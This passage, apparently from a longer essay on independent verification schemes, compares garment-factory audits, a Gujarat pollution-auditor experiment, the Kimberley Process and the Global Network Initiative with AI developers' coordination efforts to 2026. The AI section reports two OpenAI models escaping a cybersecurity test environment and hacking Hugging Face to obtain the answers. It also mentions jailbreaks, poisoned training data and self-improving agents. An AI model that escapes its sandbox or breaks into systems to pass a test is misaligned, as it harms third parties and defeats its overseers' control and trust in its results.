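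Commercial audits also generally left out subcontractors, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*. The Accord required brands to disclose every supplier, including subcontractors, and the committee published a combined list that did not show which brand used which factory. But a factory that got less than 10% of its orders from a brand might receive only a limited inspection for serious risks. If a supplier secretly passed work to an unlisted workshop, the inspectors would not know to go there. New Wave was a subcontractor, although Loblaw had approved the arrangement.

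Bangladeshi factory owners and officials also disliked having foreign brands and unions police a national industry. The Accord's authors had tried to prevent this by tying their programme to the government's own plan for fire safety and giving the ILO a role. It was not enough. After a challenge in Bangladesh's courts, the Accord agreed to hand its local work to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over in 2020. ("RMG" stands for ready-made garments.)

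The new council's board has 18 directors, divided equally among factory owners, brands and unions. The unions' share fell from a half to a third, and the owners of the inspected factories got a say in running the inspections. In November 2020 the owners' association described this as an equal voice for everyone involved. Clean Clothes Campaign's *BGMEA Issues Statement with False Claims and Unsubstantiated Commitments* disputes that, with reason, because owners and brands can outvote the unions by two to one whenever they both want to keep costs down.

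In a later memo, the Clean Clothes Campaign argued that the council had become slower and less rigorous in cutting off dangerous factories, and complained of endless delays to the boiler programme. The campaign is hardly neutral, since it helped create the Accord and wants the old independence back. But the council's own figures support the complaint about boilers. Regular follow-up visits began only in June 2025, eight years after the Multifabs explosion. The programme has been firmer where inspectors found critical defects. Of the 641 boilers with such defects, 51% have had confirmed repairs and the rest are shut down, some permanently.

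The contract between brands and unions has continued alongside the council. The parties renewed it in 2018 and widened it in 2021 into an International Accord, which added a programme in Pakistan. *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord* (Lawler, 2026) reports that the accord had 300 signatories in September 2026, the most so far. This growth suggests that brands can accept binding terms, but brands may also be joining because the agreement has become less demanding in Bangladesh.

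In July 2026 government inspectors stopped production at three garment factories over the safety of their buildings (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*). The government can close any factory, whereas the brands can only withdraw their own orders. A factory that supplies only the local market or buyers who never signed therefore has no orders to lose under the Accord.

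### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Accord changed several things at once: who chose the inspector, who paid, who could read the reports and what happened to factories that ignored them. It also had no comparison group. Much better evidence on the auditor's incentives comes from an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

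Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit. An auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, the regulator, auditors and plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable.

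Audit prices were a good indication of why. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $500 at the time). The economists estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who did that work at the average price would have lost about 16,000 rupees, so presumably many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

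The study covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. For two years, 2009 and 2010, the new system worked as follows:

1. The research team assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
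3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the economists could use the same kind of evidence to compare both sets of auditors.

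#### How much the auditors had been hiding

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% did in the repeat measurements. Honest mistakes would not have clustered just below the limit as these reports did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the repeat measurements fell.

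The next table shows the results for all the pollutants together, calculated from the economists' estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more violations at the plants where they were assigned and paid centrally, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system still placed too many readings just below the limit for particles.

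#### Cleaner water from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance.

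The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most plants that cleaned up had started far above it. These plants had the most to fear from truthful reports, because Gujarat's regulator was much more likely to act on large violations. When its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%.

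The size of the effect depends on a few extreme readings in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and her colleagues argue against capping because the plants with those extreme readings had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty. Even the lower figure is an improvement, and the fall in false reporting does not depend on those plants.

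#### Four changes in one package

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the new system introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat measurements together at every plant it covered. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

The bonus for accuracy started only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at that point, but the economists did not randomise the timing, so other changes could explain some or all of the rise.

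They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, repeat measurements would have to counteract the rewards for leniency. A higher fee without any checking might just give auditors more money for the same false reports. With random assignment at the old price, auditors could not afford to take the measurements. This reasoning is convincing, but a government that adopted only one or two of the changes to save money would be guessing at the result.

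About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that. The study's two years may also have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the rules, such as bribing the people who repeat the measurements. Funds raised for the study paid for the scheme, so a permanent one would need a levy or public funding. It might still be worth the money. A rough estimate put the costs at $1,300 a plant and the benefits at $7,300, although the benefits rest on uncertain assumptions about the harm pollution does.

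### Choosing, paying and acting on the result

| | Loblaw's audits of New Wave | The Accord of 2013 | New system in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker | The buyer | Brands and unions jointly | Researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | The brands | A central pool |
| Who received the findings | The buyer | The public | The regulator and the plant |
| Who could punish the factory or plant | The buyer, which did not | The brands, which unions could take to arbitration | The regulator |

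Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal even though they didn't belong to the plants they checked. Commercial auditors are often called independent on that basis alone. Gujarat's auditors were just as independent in that sense under the new system, but their behaviour changed because a package of reforms stopped plants from choosing and paying them and made lying easier to detect.

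An honest auditor would not have been enough at Rana Plaza. Loblaw asked no questions even though Bureau Veritas had given it 30 reasons to. In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and under the Accord, unions could enforce the contract that brands had signed. Both schemes also needed someone who could impose an inspector on a reluctant company. The regulator did this in Gujarat, and the factories' biggest customers did it in Bangladesh. Anyone who wants to assign evaluators to AI companies will have to find someone with equivalent power.

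## When civil society groups walk out: conflict diamonds and internet freedom

Campaign groups in most agreements with industry cannot take a company to binding arbitration, as unions could under the Bangladesh Accord. If companies or governments ignore them, they can complain or leave. Campaign groups helped to create the Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which deals with government demands on technology companies, but some of the best-known groups later left.

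### A passport for rough diamonds

In the 1990s rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to buy weapons. Global Witness (2011), a campaign group founded in London, dates its first exposure of this trade to 1998. Southern African governments feared that a consumer boycott would also ruin honest mines, so they invited other governments, diamond companies and campaigners to Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000. The convenors therefore had a large stake in the result. The certification scheme took effect in 2003 and works as follows:

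1. An exporter takes rough diamonds to a government office, which has to satisfy itself that they do not come from rebels.
2. The office seals them in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate with their weight, value and origin.
3. Customs officials in the importing country check the parcel against the certificate.
4. Participating countries trade rough diamonds only with each other, so a country outside the scheme loses most of its legal market.

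The certificate's reliability depends on the honesty of the government that issues it. Information about origin can also be lost after the first export, because traders mix stones from several countries and the new certificate for a re-exported parcel may give the origin only as "mixed".

Other participants check a government's controls through peer review visits. A team of foreign officials, with members from industry and civil society, inspects mines, export offices and records. The host has to invite them, and years can pass between visits. Trade statistics provide another check, because a country should not export more diamonds than it mines and imports. In 2004 the Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo after a review team found that the country could not account for the diamonds it was exporting, and did not readmit it until 2007.

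The scheme is much weaker against governments that abuse people in their own diamond fields. It defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. If soldiers kill miners and take over a field for the state, diamonds from that field can still get a certificate.

The Kimberley Process can change its definition of conflict diamonds only by consensus among governments. Industry and civil society attend as observers and have no veto, even though Abbott and Snidal place the scheme midway between states, firms and campaigners. The European Union takes part as a single member, so the 86 countries have about 60 vetoes. If each veto holder had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass only about 30% of the time (0.98^60). Unlike a chair at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the chair of the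 Kimberley Process cannot overrule an objection once the group has answered it.

It is hard to say how much the scheme reduced the trade in conflict diamonds, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, the year before it began.

### Marange

Prospectors rushed to the Marange fields in eastern Zimbabwe in 2006. Two years later the army seized the area and killed about 200 miners, according to Global Witness. Campbell writes in *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process* that government forces fired on miners from helicopters, and that Human Rights Watch was still documenting abuses in August 2011.

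The killings did not make these conflict diamonds, because the killers worked for the government. But Zimbabwe's poor controls on smuggling did break the rules, and in 2009 the Kimberley Process put exports from Marange under a monitor's supervision. In 2010 Zimbabwean police arrested Farai Maguwu, a local researcher who had been documenting abuses in Marange, days after he met the monitor. They held him for about five weeks. Civil society groups were supposed to give the scheme evidence that governments would not, and Maguwu's arrest showed how dangerous that could be.

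Campaigners protested in several ways before anyone resigned. In June 2011 the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition (2011), which brings together groups from Africa and elsewhere, told a meeting in Kinshasa that the scheme was "unable to hold to account participants that break the rules". It also complained that other members had stayed silent while Zimbabwe's minister treated them with contempt. According to Global Witness, the coalition walked out of one of the scheme's regular meetings and then boycotted the next, held in Kinshasa in October and November. At that meeting, governments approved exports by two companies operating in Marange.

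Global Witness left the Kimberley Process on 5 December 2011. Annie Dunnebacke, a senior campaigner, told the trade magazine JCK that the decision was permanent and the group had reached "the point of diminishing returns". The group also objected to how the scheme had dealt with Venezuela and Ivory Coast. Dunnebacke said the aim was to draw attention to standards under which companies check their own supply chains, not to destroy the scheme overnight. The group promised to keep working with the civil society coalition from outside.

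The diamond industry wanted Global Witness to stay in the Kimberley Process. The president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry in the scheme, replied that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged", according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme*. Jewellery Business' *Global Witness quits Kimberley Process* reported that the head of the diamond exchanges' federation called Global Witness the most experienced campaign group in the scheme. Both men had an interest in keeping a critic whose presence made their product look cleaner, but they were right that the other groups would have less expertise to draw on without it.

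In December 2017 the Canadian group IMPACT left too, arguing that the certificates gave consumers false confidence about where their diamonds came from. Under its earlier name, Partnership Africa Canada, it had exposed the role of diamonds in Sierra Leone's war. The two groups that had done most to create the scheme had now both concluded that it misled the public.

### Fifteen years of talks about a definition

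The United States tried and failed to widen the definition of conflict diamonds when it chaired the Kimberley Process in 2012. A three-year review ended in 2019 with changes that IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) calls insignificant. Shamiso Mtisi, the Zimbabwean coordinator of the civil society coalition, described the closing meeting as "a sad and surreal spectacle".

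Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put more pressure on the scheme and made agreement harder. In May 2025 an association of 15 African producing countries proposed new wording for the definition of conflict diamonds, which the World Diamond Council said had broad support. Governments could not agree on it in Dubai that November. The European External Action Service's *Kimberley Process*, a statement for the European Union, argued that the definition should cover widespread violence by states and complained that the meeting had been unable to discuss Russia, which mines about a third of the world's diamonds. The chair, from the United Arab Emirates, blamed "a handful of states" for importing a geopolitical dispute, according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition*. The coalition said vetoes came from all sides.

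Delegates in Dubai could not even agree on who should chair the scheme in 2026, JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) reported. India later became chair and hosted the next annual meeting in New Delhi. The World Diamond Council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, opened by asking for "a decision on two words". The meeting ended on 4 December 2026 without a decision, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, and VanderLinden said he would ask Ghana, the next chair, to take up the issue.

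These governments have a self-interested reason to prefer the old definition. It targets rebels, who do not attend the meetings, so it restricts none of the members, but a rule about state violence could be used against any member with an army near a mine.

### Technology companies and the police

The Global Network Initiative also began with a scandal. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data that led to the arrest of a journalist, Shi Tao, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. In 2006 members of the US Congress publicly questioned Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, and proposed a law to restrict what they could do abroad. Unlike the advertisers in the Do Not Track talks, these companies could expect a worse outcome from refusing to negotiate than from negotiating.

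Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Two nonprofits convened the talks that led to it: Business for Social Responsibility, which advises companies, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, the civil liberties group that later supplied a co-chair for Do Not Track.

Member companies promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when a government asks for data or wants content removed. They still obey local law, but they should interpret demands narrowly, ask for clarification and challenge some in court. Companies have about half the seats on GNI's board, and the other three groups share the rest. If the companies vote together, they need little other support to win decisions that take only a simple majority, including whether an assessor is independent enough.

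#### Eight cases per company

Every two or three years, an outside assessor examines each company. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. A GNI committee accredits assessors and trains them.
2. The company picks one from the list and negotiates the price, which it pays itself.
3. Campaigners, academics and investors suggest cases to study. The company and the assessor then agree on the final selection, usually eight cases. If they reject a suggestion, the assessor has to explain why in the report.
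4. The company or the assessor drafts the answers and case studies, and the assessor checks them against documents and interviews.
5. The company can remove confidential information, and a law firm checks the report for antitrust problems.
6. The committee questions the company and the assessor. The board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to carry out GNI's principles "with improvement over time".

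Assessors must follow a gifts policy and cannot take a job with the company until 12 months after the assessment, according to the Global Network Initiative's (GNI) *Assessment FAQ*. But the company still chooses and pays the assessor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, where the risk of losing their licence did not keep auditors honest. GNI's best protection is probably outsiders' right to suggest cases, because a company would find it awkward to reject the most notorious ones.

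Eight cases are very few for a company that receives thousands of government requests a year. If a company mishandled 1% of requests and the assessor picked eight at random, the chance of finding even one mishandled request would be 8%. If it mishandled 10%, the chance would be 57%. In practice the cases are not random. Campaigners try to pick difficult ones, but they can only suggest cases they have heard about.

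The public gets the board's verdict on each company and a summary of the cases, most of them anonymous. Companies can keep any non-public information out of the summary. If a company fails, the board can order corrections, put it under special review or expel it. In the first four rounds, the board never found that a company had failed. The companies may have behaved well, but good faith is also an easy standard to meet, especially when some of the board's members are companies that will be assessed too.

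### Orders that nobody may mention

In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden began revealing how the US National Security Agency collected data from American internet companies. The companies had received secret orders and could not legally discuss them, even with their partners in GNI.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that had belonged to GNI from the start, resigned on 10 October. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) wrote that it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on knowledge of the companies' security. It doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover what governments did secretly in the name of national security. EFF did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and it credited GNI with helping to make them more aware of surveillance and censorship.

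This problem would remain even if someone else chose and paid the assessor. If a company would get the same clean report whether it had no secret orders or had some it could not mention, readers cannot learn from it whether such orders exist. In Kazakhstan, American scientists could at least guess that a nuclear test was coming when Soviet officials told them to switch off their instruments, but an effective gag order gives outsiders no such warning.

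GNI requires assessors to report whether they had enough information and to comment whenever a company withheld something that materially affected their work. This helps when a company can admit that it is withholding something, for example because of a contract or a lawyer's advice, but not when the law also forbids that admission.

In July 2016 the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) found that Yahoo, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and LinkedIn complied with GNI's principles (GNI, 2016). Three months later, Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for the US government. Yahoo called the report misleading. Obeying a secret order would not necessarily break GNI's principles, since members have to follow the law, but if the board did not know about the search, it could not judge how hard Yahoo had resisted it.

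Only a government can fix this, by relaxing the secrecy or giving someone outside the company clearance to see the orders. In November 2013 GNI joined other groups in asking Congress for reform, and in January 2014 the Justice Department let companies publish roughly how many national security orders they received, in ranges such as 0 to 999. The ranges give the public some idea of the scale, but an assessor cannot use them to check how a company handled a particular order. An outside evaluator at an AI company would face the same obstacle if the company did classified work for a government.

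### Two more resignations and a new round

Two groups left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2016 for different reasons. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complained in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) that the board had retreated from judging whether companies complied. The center also thought GNI could not do its job on well under $1 million a year and had settled the terms for admitting seven telecom companies too soon. Human Rights in China, a founding member, resigned that July. In *HRIC Resigns Global Network Initiative Membership* (2016), it said it still supported GNI's principles but wanted to use its resources to deal with China in other ways.

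GNI kept growing, and by the end of 2025 it had 125 members, including 19 that joined that year (Anjum, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). Its assessments grew too. In the 2021/2022 round, assessors examined 11 companies, interviewed 114 people and studied 88 cases (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*, 2023).

The latest round began with six companies in 2025: Google, Meta, Verizon, Zoom, the African telecom company MTN and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The last three had never had a GNI assessment. According to *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026), Zoom was told to set up a human rights team under a senior manager, MTN to simplify its handbook for local staff, and Wikimedia to write down how it responds to governments. This advice is sensible, but it concerns procedures,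 and users cannot learn from it how often a company gave in to a government when it could have refused. GNI planned to cover companies assessed in 2026, including Microsoft and Cloudflare, in its next annual report.

### What leaving achieved

Walking out is the strongest sanction civil society groups have in both schemes, because they cannot fine anyone or close a market. The walkouts did not achieve much: the definition of a conflict diamond is the same fifteen years after Global Witness left, and EFF's departure did not give GNI's assessors access to secret orders.

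A resignation hurts a scheme by reducing its credibility, which matters only if those who can change the rules need that credibility. Zimbabwe needed permission to export, and other governments gave it regardless of what Global Witness thought. Technology companies care more about their reputations, so EFF had more influence over them. But the companies could not change the secrecy laws EFF objected to, and its resignation could not make them do what those laws forbade.

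A scheme can also easily survive the loss of one group. Suppose four groups each add 5 to the value of a scheme's label, and the reform they want would leave the other members 12 worse off. The others will put up with losing 5 if one group leaves, but if three leave together they lose 15, and reform becomes the better choice. Threatening to leave is also more effective than leaving, since a group that has left for good has nothing more to withdraw. The coalition's boycott in 2011 was temporary, so it still had something to withdraw, but governments approved the Marange exports without the coalition.

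Groups that stay in a weak scheme lend it credibility. In November 2026 the Israeli Diamond Industry's *The Kimberley Process* (2026) still described the scheme to buyers as one that "brings together governments, the diamond industry, and civil society". That description is true, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that campaigners vouch for the diamonds. The coalition tries to prevent this by criticising the scheme from inside. After the New Delhi meeting, it publicly listed abuses against small-scale miners and wars involving participating countries, and argued that the Kimberley Process should deal with any armed conflict that diamonds help to fund.

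That argument also supports staying, since it treats the Kimberley Process as the place where governments should have to answer for such conflicts. Members of the coalition can question officials directly and join review visits. A local group may need that access more than Global Witness did, because it has fewer other ways to reach foreign governments.

GNI's vice-chair, Usama Khilji, who comes from a Pakistani digital rights group, defends it in more positive terms, praising its willingness to change, its decisions by consensus and its "regular mechanism for accountability", Anjum reports. As vice-chair, he would be expected to speak well of GNI. But if all the campaigners left, only academics and investors would remain to suggest awkward cases, and the assessments would probably get worse. Even EFF wrote that it supported other groups' wish to stay.

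Staying is therefore easier to defend when members are free to publish their criticisms and can still either obtain evidence or influence what the verifier examines. EFF had good reason to leave because GNI was asking it to endorse statements it could not check. Global Witness also had good reason, because buyers were taking the certificate as an assurance that Global Witness no longer believed. In both cases, leaving was more effective as a way to stop misleading the public than as a way to change the rules.

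## How AI developers have tried to agree, 2016 to 2026

The Partnership on AI was the first lasting body to bring the main AI rivals together. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. Companies and outsiders had equal numbers of seats on the board, and charities and universities soon outnumbered companies among the members. In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now left, much as the Electronic Frontier Foundation had left the Global Network Initiative seven years earlier. Access Now said it had seen no sign that the partnership had changed how member companies behaved.

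The partnership publishes voluntary guidance on matters such as labelling AI-made images and releasing large models safely. Baidu, its best-known Chinese member, joined in 2018 and left in 2020.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from advanced technology, invited AI researchers and company leaders to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The institute kept 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that AI systems that can repeatedly improve themselves need strict controls. Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the list. The biologists had written containment levels that the NIH could make a condition of its grants. The AI principles had no such levels, and the companies had no common funder that could require them to comply.

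Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by nonprofits, have brought senior scientists from China and the West together for a few days at a time, much as the Pugwash conferences did. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on "red lines" for AI, one of which was that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. They signed as individuals, so their agreement bound no company or government.

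| Body | Who pays | Who decides | Who takes part | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Companies and charitable foundations | A board of companies and outsiders | Companies, charities, universities, media | Voluntary guidance |
| Asilomar principles (2017) | A charity | Participants, with 90% support needed | Invited researchers and company leaders | 23 principles |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Member companies | Member companies | Large AI developers | Shared warnings, technical reports |
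| International Dialogues on AI Safety (2023) | Donors | Participants, as individuals | Invited Chinese and Western scientists | Joint statements |

The two groups most willing to discuss restraint, at Asilomar and in the dialogues, had no power over the companies. The companies have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, but only to share information.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

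Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is a trade association by the definition used here. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to warn each other about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

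- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, such as people who try to break into a model or manipulate it, and the methods they use
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at designing biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human direction.

Sharing is voluntary and limited to serious risks to national security and public safety. The Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers defining the scope and arranging legal protections. Before that, it had tested the idea by alerting other members' researchers when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

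Only member firms receive the information shared through the Frontier Model Forum. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's original mandate was for a mechanism to share information between industry, civil society and government. An outsider currently cannot tell whether a member has kept a warning to itself.

Companies have good reason to share the first two kinds of information. A trick that defeats one model often works on others, so each member can expect useful warnings in return for its own. The DNA screening companies benefited in this way when they repaired their software together. Sharing capabilities of concern is more awkward, because a company that reports one may also reveal to its competitors how far its unreleased model has advanced.

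The best-known use of the Forum is against a commercial threat. In April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a company collects large numbers of answers from a rival's model and trains its own model on them. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, and it breaks the American companies' terms of service.

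Copying arguably falls within the agreement, since a copied model may have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. But the three companies would have wanted to stop it anyway, because the copies take their customers. The report is good evidence that fierce competitors can work together through a body they control when they have a common opponent. It also makes the Forum an unlikely convenor for any deal that must include Chinese developers.

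### How restraint reached the agenda

When the Forum was new, Alaga and Schuett had already proposed, in *Coordinated pausing*, that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work whenever a model failed. The developer whose model failed would notify the others, who would pause related work too. All of them would then analyse the danger and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Developers could use the Forum's agreement to give this notice, but it doesn't oblige the company that sends a warning, or those that receive it, to pause anything.

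Calls for a pause had little effect on the companies at first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, but the main developers carried on. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then. The models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people well, so researchers studying those problems would have had little evidence to work with. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

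Two developments changed the discussion in the summer of 2026. The first was that AI was doing a growing share of AI research. In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs its own successor. The essay raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified slowdown. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) pointed out that antitrust law might forbid such a slowdown.

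The second was a break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July. Two of its models, while taking a cybersecurity test, had escaped from the test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

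On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated research could advance AI faster than people could understand or control it, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a head of safety at Google DeepMind.

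The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. This helps explain how so many employees of rival companies could sign, even though their personal comments differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive, while others mainly wanted more time for society to adapt. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

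Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the statement, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he had discussed pacing tools with the White House. By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more urgent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

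### Amodei's levels of agreement

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He feared that within six to twelve months, the entire internet could be taken over by a swarm of AI agents that were as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable. His plan has three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

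For this last step he listed four levels of agreement, which ABC News sets out from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Governments ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. They test models for dangers such as cyberattacks before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They set a "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself.
4. They substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

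The order makes sense. No government gains much from letting the public make biological weapons, so agreeing to the first level means giving up little. At the second, a tester can examine a finished model, though each side would have to trust that the other had submitted every model it released. At the third and fourth, a verifier would need to know what happens inside companies and secret government laboratories long before they have anything to release.

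Amodei argued for the speed limit by comparing it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. That is true only if both sides slow down. Suppose American developers are ahead by what used to be six months of progress, and self-improving AI lets either country move at four times the old pace. Both agree to slow to twice the old pace. If Chinese developers secretly continue at four times the old pace, they gain two months of progress every month and catch up in three months. If both had agreed to stop altogether, the cheating side would gain four months of progress every month and catch up in six weeks, so a verifier has to detect cheating sooner under a stricter agreement.

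### What Altman, Musk and Trump replied

Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators. But he added that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work is expensive. He also said OpenAI need not wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption. Days earlier, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI had said it would work with other developers with or without government support, and that this could include deciding when development should slow or stop. Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, which is at least some evidence that he meant what he said.

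Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied, "Dario is right." Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supported the idea. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. If the other American companies had slowed down without Meta, a well-funded competitor would have carried on.

President Trump was hostile. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. The next day he called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call to a conference where the head of the chipmaker Nvidia was speaking. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also reports that Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation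 that could bankrupt them.

A fairly ordinary answer to Trump's question is that companies often want a rule that also binds their competitors, because it lets them take a precaution without losing customers. DNA makers that already screen their orders support a screening law partly for this reason.

NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, would support a decision by the companies to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but said they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected them of worrying about lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks was right that any company can pause dangerous work, as OpenAI had just done. But a company that pauses alone for a year does nothing about its rivals' models, which were a large part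 of what worried Amodei.

#### Two views of the same race

Much of this disagreement stems from different views of how dangerous the technology is. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the AI race is a "stag hunt". In this game, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after a hare only for fear that another hunter will. In the earlier example of two rivals, by contrast, a party got 5 for racing alone and only 3 for shared restraint, so it was tempted to cheat even if it trusted the other completely.

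A risk of disaster can turn one game into the other. Suppose racing alone brings a chance r of a disaster that costs the racer 20, and shared restraint avoids it. Racing alone is then worth

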